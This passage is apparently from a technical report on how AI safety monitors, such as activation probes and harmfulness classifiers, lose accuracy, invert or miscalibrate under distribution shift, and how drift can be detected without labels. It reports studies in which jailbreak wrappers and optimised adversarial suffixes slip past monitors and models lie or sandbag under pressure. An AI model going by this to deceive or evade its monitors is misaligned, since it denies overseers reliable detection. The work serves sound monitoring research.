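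Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a wrapper weakens the features their monitor reads and separately changes whatever makes the model comply. That wouldn't explain the results on plain prompts, which have no wrapper. A simpler explanation may be that the model tends to refuse requests it represents as harmful, and the monitor reads the same model's internals, so a high score partly predicts refusal.

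The same monitor also inverted on Japanese prompts, but this time only the data changed and the label was still harmful intent. Its AUROC was 0.228 on Japanese translations, compared with 0.802 on Chinese and 0.778 on French ones. Two linear classifiers built on the same attention measurements, and just as accurate on the original data, fell to between 0.01 and 0.08. Luo and colleagues don't count the Japanese result as clean evidence that the monitor fails on Japanese, because the translation contributed to it. An operator whose users rely on translation software might still have the same problem.

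A developer can check whether a data shift reversed a monitor's ranking by measuring its AUROC on data like the training data, using the label that matters in use. If the AUROC is already below 0.5 on that data, the monitor is predicting the wrong thing even without a shift. If it is well above 0.5 on that data but below 0.5 on new data, the shift caused the reversal.

For attack success, that check requires running the prompts through the model that the monitor will protect, because success depends on the model as well as the prompt. When Luo and colleagues kept the scores from Llama but used other models to answer the prompts, the AUROC for success was 0.163 with Qwen and 0.491 with Mistral. The check also requires deciding which responses are harmful. A second automated judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, though the AUROC with its labels was again 0.220, and no human reviewers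 checked either judge.

The monitor had access to the information needed to predict success. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features, with success as the label, its AUROC on the wrapped harmful requests was 0.930. Its AUROC was 0.875 on kinds of wrapper missing from its training data and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. Earlier work they cite found that probes trained directly on success could fall below chance on unfamiliar families of attack, so a monitor trained on the right label also needs a transfer matrix.

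## Testing for weaker rankings and thresholds that do not carry over

Most of the transfers described above did not reverse the ranking. More often, a monitor's AUROC falls on new data but stays above 0.5, which means its score still ranks cases better than chance but less accurately than before. Other monitors rank new cases well enough, but their original threshold produces far more alarms than the developer intended, or almost none. A developer can test for both problems before release.

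### What the detector learned instead

Researchers have suggested that lie detectors generalise badly because they are trained on off-policy lies, which are written by a person or another model rather than by the monitored model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They put open models in 12 kinds of situation that encourage lying. In one, the model plays chess under threat of permanent shutdown if it plays too well. In another, it speaks for a drug company that does not want to discuss contamination. The researchers asked each question neutrally to establish what the model believed, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then checked these possible lies and changed about a quarter of the labels.

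Next, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lie and holding out the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training data. On the held-out kinds it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than the same models with prompting alone. Training on the model's own lies is therefore not enough to produce a general lie detector, though the origin of the lies may still matter.

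The detectors that did transfer worked on deception that superficially resembled their training data. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do an ASCII task also worked when a model deliberately played chess badly, which is another way of claiming to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay. Training on more kinds of lie didn't help with new kinds, whereas Kumar's probes recovered almost completely on new writing styles after training on other styles. Variety in the training data seems to help most when the new data vary in the same way.

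Some of the labels are doubtful, which makes the 0.70–0.75 harder to interpret. GPT-5 changed 46% of the labels for one type of flattery. In another setting, a model picked the answer marked with a star and justified it without mentioning the star, but it may not have known that the star influenced its choice. A detector can score well on such cases by learning to recognize the setting, which doesn't help in other settings.

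Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what probes for harmful prompts rely on by editing the prompts. Their probes read the activations at a prompt's last token and were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. So the probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful requests. They had also learned some alarming words, and flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

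On unfamiliar datasets, these probes missed most harmful prompts. One of them, built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and 5.4% of the benign requests in another collection. Both figures come from a single threshold, which is not enough to determine how well the probe ranks requests. If a monitor has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* at one threshold, its AUROC can lie anywhere between *r*(1 − *f*) and 1 − *f*(1 − *r*), which here is between 0.005 and 0.946. The probe could be inverted or uninformative, or it could rank as well as the bell-curve monitor but have its threshold in the wrong place. A test for lost information therefore has to report the AUROC on harmful and benign cases that both come from the new setting.

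The two classes must also differ only in the label. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, describe a detector for sandbagging that caught 89% of cases in an evaluation that mixed text from several models. When all the text came from the same model, it caught 2%, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing. Luo and colleagues show how easily a test can create such a cue. When they encoded only the harmful prompts in a cipher or a similar scheme, their monitor's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, while a statistic that measures how evenly a text uses its characters reached 0.997 or above. When they encoded the benign prompts too, the monitor's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance, so its higher score on the first test was not evidence that it could read ciphers.

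### Confident scores and missing answers

A monitor that ranks no better than chance may still give confident scores. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from two small Qwen models, then added noise to the embeddings to simulate a model update. The AUROC fell from 85% to chance, but mean confidence, the average probability assigned to the predicted class, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

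The bell-curve monitor shows why. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to every score. The standard deviation within each class grows from 1 to √10, and the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.67. If the operator still uses the old formula to convert scores to probabilities, and calls a case harmful above 50%, accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. But mean confidence rises from 84% to 92%, because the noise pushes many scores far from zero and the formula assigns higher confidence to scores farther from zero.

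The experiment is weaker evidence about real updates than its abstract suggests. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of magnitude 0.02 turns the embeddings by about 1°. But the formula in their appendix adds noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates of a vector of length 1, so the noise has a total length of about 0.6 and turns the embedding by about 31°. They also report that the AUROC collapses when they add the same small vector to every embedding. This is surprising, because it should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, which would put the threshold in the wrong place but barely change the ranking.

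Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating the models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, mostly preserved the probes' performance, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model refuses or complies were comparatively stable. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning, which seems a reasonable default because the damage is hard to predict from the kind of update alone.

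A recorded score may not reflect a model's judgement if the reply was cut off before the model gave a rating. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the danger of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, with each reply capped at 16 tokens. The cap included the tokens these models use to reason before answering, and none of the 300 replies contained a score. With a cap of 500 tokens, all three models separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly.

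It is dangerous for software to fill in a score when a reply is missing. In an earlier trial, Leong's program recorded each empty reply as 1.0, the highest danger score, so 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. If it had recorded them as 0, every attack would have passed. Either way, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the monitor looks uninformative, even though a larger cap would fix it.

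Intermediate caps are more deceptive. For o3, half of the replies to simple benign prompts contained a score at a cap of 46 tokens. For harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix (a string of characters optimised to fool a classifier), that took 117 tokens. At a cap of 80, by Leong's fitted curve, nearly every simple benign prompt would get a score, while only 13% of the harmful ones did. A developer who checked the cap on benign traffic would see a working monitor. If the software counts missing scores as safe, that monitor passes most of the attacks. If it counts them as dangerous, the monitor looks excellent in this test, but it may also flag any benign prompt that takes as long to think about. (The experiment doesn't show whether the harmful prompts needed more tokens because they were harmful, because they were longer or because of the suffix.)

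### Thresholds set on the wrong traffic

Developers often choose thresholds using whatever benign prompts they have. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using prompts that are tidier than real ones. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of ToxicChat's benign prompts, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. If its benign scores followed a bell curve, they would have shifted upward by 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. The largest of these shifts is about the size of the one in case (b) of the bell-curve example.

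A sample of only 200 prompts makes a threshold imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also did better. The Dolly thresholds also gave false-positive rates above 5% on WildChat, another collection from real users, in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model, so the problem was not specific to MTK.

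Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false-positive rate there to between 3% and 5%. But its mean recall over twelve jailbreak families fell from 97% to 57% with Llama-2, and from 93% to 74% with Llama-3. Much of the recall under the old threshold had depended on a higher false-positive rate than the developer had meant to allow.

Thresholds can also fail to carry over between collections of prompts from real users. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that thresholds flagging 1% of prompts from WildChat flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS, a similar collection. Thresholds high enough to flag only 1% of LMSYS prompts flag 0.2–0.5% of WildChat prompts.

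A stricter threshold can reduce recall without controlling false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. Its stricter threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration cases for either of two models, but on new kinds of request and new source formats it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, it also cut the number of genuine problems detected from 11 out of 19 to one.

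Longer prompts can raise or lower scores, depending on how a probe combines its readings from different tokens. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of it computer code. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over so many tokens. A probe that uses the highest readings in the prompt missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, since more tokens mean more chances of a high reading. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average, missed 87.9% of the attacks. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced this to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Kramár and colleagues also designed probes that did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

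Luo and colleagues conclude that distribution shift harms calibration and thresholds before ranking. The table gives their results for the monitor that uses attention patterns. The calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and its accuracy. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The old threshold is a predicted probability of 50%, and the new one comes from a labelled sample of that row's data.

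| Data | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English, translated and back | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Jailbreak collection | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

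These figures only partly support the conclusion. Where the threshold did badly, the ranking had deteriorated too. The monitor misordered 1.5% of pairs on data like its training data, but between 14% and 22% in the last four rows. Moving the threshold recovered less than a third of the lost F1 in each of those rows, and it made F1 slightly worse on the Chinese prompts. The ranking and the threshold both held up in the English round trip.

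Part of the problem also existed before the shift. The monitor's slope was only 0.54 on data like its training data, so a stated 50% did not mean a true probability of 50% even there. Platt scaling on such data raised F1 on the jailbreak collection from 0.559 to 0.667 without any labels from that collection, close to the 0.678 that the best threshold would have achieved. A threshold that is correct on the original data may therefore carry over better than the table suggests. But the same correction raised the calibration error on the round-trip prompts from 0.041 to 0.171, so a developer should check it on every dataset before adopting it.

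Thresholds for low false-positive rates are more likely to fail when the data shift. Luo and colleagues set one using benign prompts like those in the training data, and it caught 3% of the harmful prompts in the jailbreak collection. The right threshold for that collection would have caught 25%.

### The highest benign scores

A threshold for 1% or 5% false positives depends on the few benign cases with the highest scores. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks on Llama-2, but the attack prompts had such similar scores that a small change in the threshold could decide whether it caught few or all of them. MTK caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and would have caught them all at 7.6%. At thresholds for 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that read model internals averaged more than 42% recall over the twelve attack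 families, although the highest mean AUROC among them was 0.962.

Gao's probe is a more extreme example: it had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases. It read the activations of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B just after a planted instruction had reached it. Gao set the threshold on 100 separate benign cases and ran the final test only once. The probe also raised no false alarms on the 75 benign test cases, so the threshold was above nearly every score. Given the 38 misses, we can be 95% confident that the true recall is below about 7.6%.

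Other monitors in the same experiment erred in the opposite direction, raising false alarms on 18.7–20.0% of the benign test cases with thresholds meant to allow 10%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of the activation monitor having a rate as high as its 18.7% would be about 0.2%.

Gao tried training a monitor directly for the tail by optimising the ranking only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. The task was a different one, predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. In a version aimed at 5%, recall fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. These trials were exploratory and used test data that Gao had already seen.

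Before any of this, the developer needs enough benign cases to set the threshold at all. Suppose they have *m* independent benign cases and use the highest of their scores as the threshold. The false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if all *m* scores happen to fall below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95^*m*. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the developer needs

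0.95^*m* ≤ 0.05, or *m* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

and therefore at least 59 cases. With 58, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% threshold, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's experiments, on agents using a web application, there were only 23 independent benign cases, too few for even a 10% threshold. Gao declined to set one, and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

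Using only the minimum number of cases lowers recall. A threshold at the highest of 59 benign scores usually allows far fewer than 5% false positives, and for the bell-curve monitor it typically gives a recall of a little under 40%, compared with 64% at a false positive rate of exactly 5%. More cases allow a less cautious threshold. With 372, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score. The guarantee still covers only false alarms, and only on traffic that resembles the calibration cases, so new traffic could still bring the kind of rise in false alarms that Tehabsim and colleagues measured.

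Independence matters most for agents, whose tasks have many steps. The earlier figure of 40% for harmless ten-step tasks that set off an alarm, at 5% per step, is 1 − 0.95^10, which assumes the steps are independent. Over twenty steps it rises to 64%. Real steps are rarely independent. For ten-step tasks, the rate stays at 5% if all the steps always trigger together, and reaches 50% if no task has more than one alarm.

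If steps are independent, a developer who wants false alarms on only 5% of ten-step tasks must reduce the rate per step to 0.51%. At that threshold the bell-curve monitor catches a single harmful step 28% of the time, down from 64%. The dependence between steps is usually unknown, so it is safer to treat the whole task as one case and score it by its highest-scoring step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. The 59 cases then have to be 59 tasks, even if those tasks contain 590 steps.

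### What to record before launch

A later AUROC of 0.85 is bad news if the monitor launched at 0.92 and no news if it launched at 0.85. The developer should therefore record the following figures before launch, shown here for the bell-curve monitor:

| Figure | Value at launch | What a later change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | A fall towards 0.5 is lost information; below 0.5 is inversion |
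| Intercept *a* and slope *b*, half the cases harmful | 0 and 1 | A change in *a* alone is a change in the general level of the scores or in the share of harmful cases |
| Mean and standard deviation of benign scores | −1 and 1 | A rise brings more false alarms |
| Mean and standard deviation of harmful scores | +1 and 1 | A fall brings more missed harm |
| False-positive rate and recall at the alarm threshold | 1% and 37% | The threshold no longer does what the developer chose it to do |
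| Recall at half and at twice that false-positive rate | 28% and 48% | A much steeper rise means that a small shift in scores could change recall drastically |
| Harmful cases cleared without review | 16% | More harm is passing unseen |
| Traffic alarmed, reviewed and cleared, if one case in a hundred is harmful | 1.4%, 15.2% and 83.4% | Either the traffic or the monitor has changed |
| Missing scores, benign and harmful | 0% and 0% | A technical fault may be posing as a judgement |

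Each figure needs a margin of error. With 100 cases of each class, an AUROC of 0.921 is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, so a later estimate of 0.89 might differ only by chance. Averages also hide the failures that matter most. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each family of attack, and the false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment. If users fall into distinct groups, the developer should also record the figures for each group.

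The figures also depend on conditions that are easy to forget a year later. Gao lists eight, including the label, the information available to the monitor, when it reads the score, the unit used to count alarms, and the data used to set the threshold. A developer should also list the version of the monitored model, the layer the probe reads, and any prompt and token cap that a language-model monitor uses.

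Keeping the labelled cases along with the results is useful because the developer can run the same cases through the model again after an update. If the scores on these identical inputs have moved, the update caused the change. If they haven't, any change in live scores must come from the traffic or from the software around the monitor.

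## What can be detected without labels

After launch, the operator sees every score straight away but learns few of the true labels. They can compare recent scores with scores from before launch, measure how unfamiliar each new case looks, or estimate the monitor's accuracy by assuming that the data have changed only in certain ways. These methods can show that something has changed, but concluding that the monitor has become uninformative, miscalibrated or inverted requires assumptions that the same data can't confirm.

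### Comparing recent traffic with a reference sample

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of scores. For each value *x*, find the share of reference scores at or below *x*, F_ref(*x*), and the same share among recent scores, F_new(*x*). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over *x* of |F_new(*x*) − F_ref(*x*)|

D is 0 if the two samples match perfectly and 1 if they don't overlap. With 100 scores in each sample and no real change, D exceeds about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so a larger D is evidence of a shift. In case (b) of the bell-curve example, where every score rises by 1, the true D is 0.38, and a hundred recent cases are usually enough to detect the shift. If a monitor gives several scores, such as one per category of harm, the operator can test each one separately and divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni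 correction).

Inputs can change a great deal without changing the scores. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) therefore compares embeddings or activations instead. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. MMD² is the average similarity between pairs of recent cases, plus the average between pairs of reference cases, minus twice the average between a recent case and a reference case. If nothing has changed, the mixed pairs are as similar as the others and the result is close to 0. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the operator pools the two samples, splits them at random many times, and recalculates MMD² for each split.

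Both tests are weak when only a small share of traffic changes. If a share ε of cases comes from a new source and the rest stay as they were, D is proportional to ε and MMD² to ε². A new attack that makes up 1% of traffic therefore produces one ten-thousandth of the MMD² it would produce if it made up all traffic.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the first systematic comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They simulated shifts in two image collections, then tried many ways of compressing the images and testing the result. The best method overall was to run KS tests on the output probabilities of the classifier already in use. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 new images and 79% when given 10,000. For shifts that affected only a tenth of the images, the figures were 25% and 66%.

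Some of the shifts they detected did no harm. In one dataset, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes slant differently. Accuracy can also be higher on the shifted data. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted income from census records was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women than on men, although its reference data came from men. An alarm there would have correctly detected the shift, but it would have been misleading as a sign that the model was doing worse.

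### A shift detector for safety classifiers

Leong tested a KS detector on four safety classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or requests with an adversarial suffix. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest KS statistic (D) in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima.

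The experiment covered 800 combinations of classifier, shift, window size and random seed. Leong counted a run as a success only if the detector raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a parallel stream of harmless prompts. The detector succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), and with the 100-score window it took 39.7 prompts on average to raise the alarm. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were due to false alarms, either before the shift or on the harmless stream.

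Leong states that the experiment measured a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, which should have made a healthy classifier's scores jump, so an alarm could be a sign that the classifier was working.

Real changes are usually smaller. In a simulation that mixed shifted prompts into harmless traffic, the KS detector caught 80% of the shifts only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total of small deviations, reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain, because on varied harmless traffic it rose to 100% in one run and stayed between 6% and 7% in another.

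The KS detector's false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong replaced the harmless test prompts with a mixture that also included creative writing, code and longer conversations. Recalibrating the detector on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. Leong had already removed prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so without recalibration the rate might be even higher on unfiltered traffic.

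Most worryingly, an attack that makes a classifier score harmful prompts as safe barely changes the score distribution, however many of the prompts are harmful. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had fooled one classifier, DeBERTa, in this way. The KS detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The software had cut the suffix off four of the longest prompts, but the other 18 scored about 0.01, much like harmless prompts.

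### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the failure

No test that works without labels can always tell a healthy monitor from an inverted one. For any stream of traffic, we can imagine a second with the same prompts, activations and scores but with every true label reversed. A monitor with an AUROC of *A* on the first stream has an AUROC of 1 − *A* on the second. A test that uses no labels receives the same data from both streams, so it gives any particular answer with the same probability for both. If it correctly reports a healthy monitor 95% of the time on the first stream, it will wrongly report one 95% of the time on the second, however much unlabelled data it uses.

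When harmful and benign cases are equally common, the noisy inversion in case (d) leaves the overall distribution of scores exactly unchanged. The two classes swap score distributions, so the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.079.

Knowing the share of harmful cases isn't enough to determine the AUROC from unlabelled data. It would let an operator rule out a reversal of all the labels, which would turn a stream with 1% harm into one with 99%, but many other labellings would remain possible. Suppose that exactly 1% of cases are harmful and that no two scores are tied. The same unlabelled data are then consistent with an AUROC of 1 if the harmful cases are the 1% with the highest scores, about 0.5 if they are scattered at random, and 0 if they are the 1% with the lowest scores.

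In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result for accuracy. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled one, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions that determine the probability of each label given the input. The same assumptions would also be enough to work out the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original problem.

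The table shows how this affects the bell-curve monitor when one case in a hundred is harmful. D is the gap between the score distributions before and after each change, with no sampling error.

| What happens | AUROC | D | Traffic raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.921 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Attackers give up, so no case is harmful | undefined | 0.007 | 1.0% |
| (a) The monitor becomes uninformative | 0.5 | 0.007 | 1.0% |
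| (c) Quiet inversion | 0.079 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| (b) All scores rise by 1 | 0.921 | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| All scores rise by 2 | 0.921 | 0.68 | 37.8% |
| (d) Noisy inversion | 0.079 | 0.67 | 36.8% |

In the first four rows, benign traffic makes up at least 99% of the total and its scores haven't changed, so the operator would see almost the same score distribution from a healthy monitor, an uninformative one and a quietly inverted one. The distribution is exactly the same whether the attackers give up or the monitor becomes uninformative.

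The operator could detect the quiet inversion's gap of 0.010, but would need roughly 20,000 recent scores even if the reference distribution were known perfectly. A rise of only 0.024 in the benign scores would also produce a gap that large, and ordinary changes in what users ask about could easily cause such a rise.

The last two rows also look alike, because in both the benign scores have risen by 2 and more than a third of traffic raises an alarm. If the harmful scores have risen too, the monitor is miscalibrated and a higher threshold will restore it. If they have fallen to −1, the monitor is inverted, and a higher threshold will reduce the false alarms but leave almost all the harm undetected.

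An alarm based on D therefore responds mainly to changes in the scores of benign cases. It goes off when every score drifts upwards, even if the ranking is still sound, but misses a drop of the few harmful cases to the bottom of the scale.

### What an assumption of label shift provides

Under some assumptions, the operator can estimate performance from unlabelled data. The most convenient is label shift, in which only the share of harmful cases changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia detector. The detector is trained when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and flags about that share for months, then flags 5% one week in January. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the likely explanation is an outbreak, and the operator can estimate its size from the detector's known error rates.

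The calculation is simple for two classes. Under label shift, a monitor keeps its old recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. If a share π of the new traffic is harmful, the share that raises an alarm is

alarm rate = *r*π + *f*(1 − π)

and therefore

π = (alarm rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as *r* and *f* differ. If they are equal, the alarm rate doesn't depend on the share of harm, and the formula divides by zero.

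For the bell-curve monitor, *r* is 37.2% and *f* is 1%. If the alarm rate rises from 1.4% to 4.6%, the formula gives a harmful share of 10%, which is correct if the assumption holds. But the operator measured *r* and *f* before the shift, so the estimate is valid only if the monitor still works as it did then. When 1% of traffic is actually harmful, the formula gives zero for both the uninformative monitor and the quietly inverted one, 25% for the upward drift of case (b), and 99% for the noisy inversion.

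The operator can test part of the label-shift assumption by looking at all the scores, not just the alarm rate. A label shift can change only the proportions of the two original bell curves. In case (b), most of the scores form a single bell curve around 0, which no mixture of the originals can match, so the operator would know that something else had happened. That failure is the easiest to repair, and the check misses the more dangerous ones. The uninformative monitor's scores perfectly fit a stream with no harm in it, and the noisy inversion's scores fit a stream that is 99% harmful. The quiet inversion's scores differ from those of a harmless stream only in that 1% of them are lower than expected.

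### What an assumption of covariate shift provides

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its old probability of harm. An operator can then estimate the monitor's performance from old labelled cases by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. This only works if the old data contain every kind of case now arriving, so old prompts that were all in English can't be reweighted to represent prompts in another language.

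The assumption is also stronger if the operator applies it to the scores instead of the full inputs. If each *score* keeps its old probability of harm, the intercept *a* and slope *b* can't have changed. The operator would then be assuming that the monitor hasn't become miscalibrated or inverted, which is what they are trying to find out.

Unlabeled data alone are not enough to decide whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, and their example also applies to the bell-curve monitor. Suppose harmful and benign cases were equally common before the shift, and 90% of scores now come from the lower bell. Under label shift, the lower bell contains only benign cases, so 10% of traffic is harmful and recall is still 37%. Under covariate shift, if we treat the score as the whole input, each score keeps its old probability of harm. About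 22% of the cases in the lower bell are then harmful, so 28% of all traffic is harmful and recall is only 16%.

(Garg and colleagues state that every classifier's error rate differs between the two assumptions. In this symmetrical example there is an exception: a classifier that calls a case harmful when its score is above 0 is wrong 15.9% of the time under both. The operator could get the accuracy right and still be wrong about the amount of harm and how much of it the monitor catches.)

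### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach uses the classifier's own confidence. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

The method worked well in tests, which mostly used images. Its estimates were typically two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The average error was below 6 percentage points on most of the datasets, but between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets where familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as new breeds of dog in the class "dog". A new attack style is a similar change, because it is an unfamiliar member of the class "harmful".

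The method gives no protection against a monitor that is confidently wrong. For example, when the classes are equally common and scores above 0 are classed as harmful, the bell-curve monitor is right 84% of the time before the shift, and the method selects a confidence level of 66%. The noisy inversion leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so the estimate stays at 84% while the true accuracy falls to 16%. In the quiet inversion, harmful cases move so far down the scale that the monitor becomes more confident about them. The estimated accuracy rises to 92%, but the true accuracy is 42%.

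Garg and colleagues show that the method can still work when a shortcut reverses, at least in a simple model. In that model, a classifier uses one feature that always indicates the right label and one shortcut. When the shortcut indicates the wrong label, the two features partly cancel, so the classifier is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. The estimate is then correct however much the shortcut's correlation with the label changes.

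That result depends on the exact shape of the distributions, and Garg and colleagues point out that the estimate becomes too high if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data. In the version of the bell-curve monitor where a shortcut contributes 1.5 of the gap of 2 between the class means and then reverses, the true accuracy falls from 84% to 31%. The method detects some of the lost confidence, but its estimate falls only to 77%.

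Other methods look for disagreement between classifiers. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes Detectron, which trains a second classifier to disagree with the deployed one on new unlabelled data. Detectron reports a harmful shift if the second classifier can disagree much more often on the new data than on data like the original training data, because this means the original training left the answers on the new data uncertain. The method in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a new classifier for every check. It learns a range of plausible final layers for the model in advance, samples many of them, and records the highest rate at which any sample disagrees with the main model.

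These methods respond less to harmless shifts than a plain KS test does, as intended. But Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. Varying the final layer also mostly affects cases near the decision boundary. A quiet inversion puts harmful cases far from that boundary, so the sampled classifiers would probably all classify them as safe.

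*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a related method that trains a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors. An operator using it would have to trust the error model on the same unfamiliar data.

A second monitor with different training is more promising against targeted attacks. Leong compared DeBERTa's and Llama Guard's scores on 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attacker had optimised a suffix against it. The two disagreed enough to raise an alarm on 37 of them (75.5%), but on only 12.2% when the suffixes were random. An attacker with full access to both monitors can do better. In a test with two versions of the same classifier, Leong optimised suffixes against both at once, and 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe got past the pair. When two monitors disagree about a case,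 at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If both rely on the same shortcut, they can also agree and both be wrong.

### Flagging unfamiliar cases

KS and MMD tests compare whole samples, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each case by how much it differs from the training data. The score does not indicate whether the case is dangerous. A monitoring system can send unfamiliar cases to a reviewer even if the monitor scores them as safe.

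One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs safe training conversations through a model, records the activations, and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A new case with activations *x* has the distance

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

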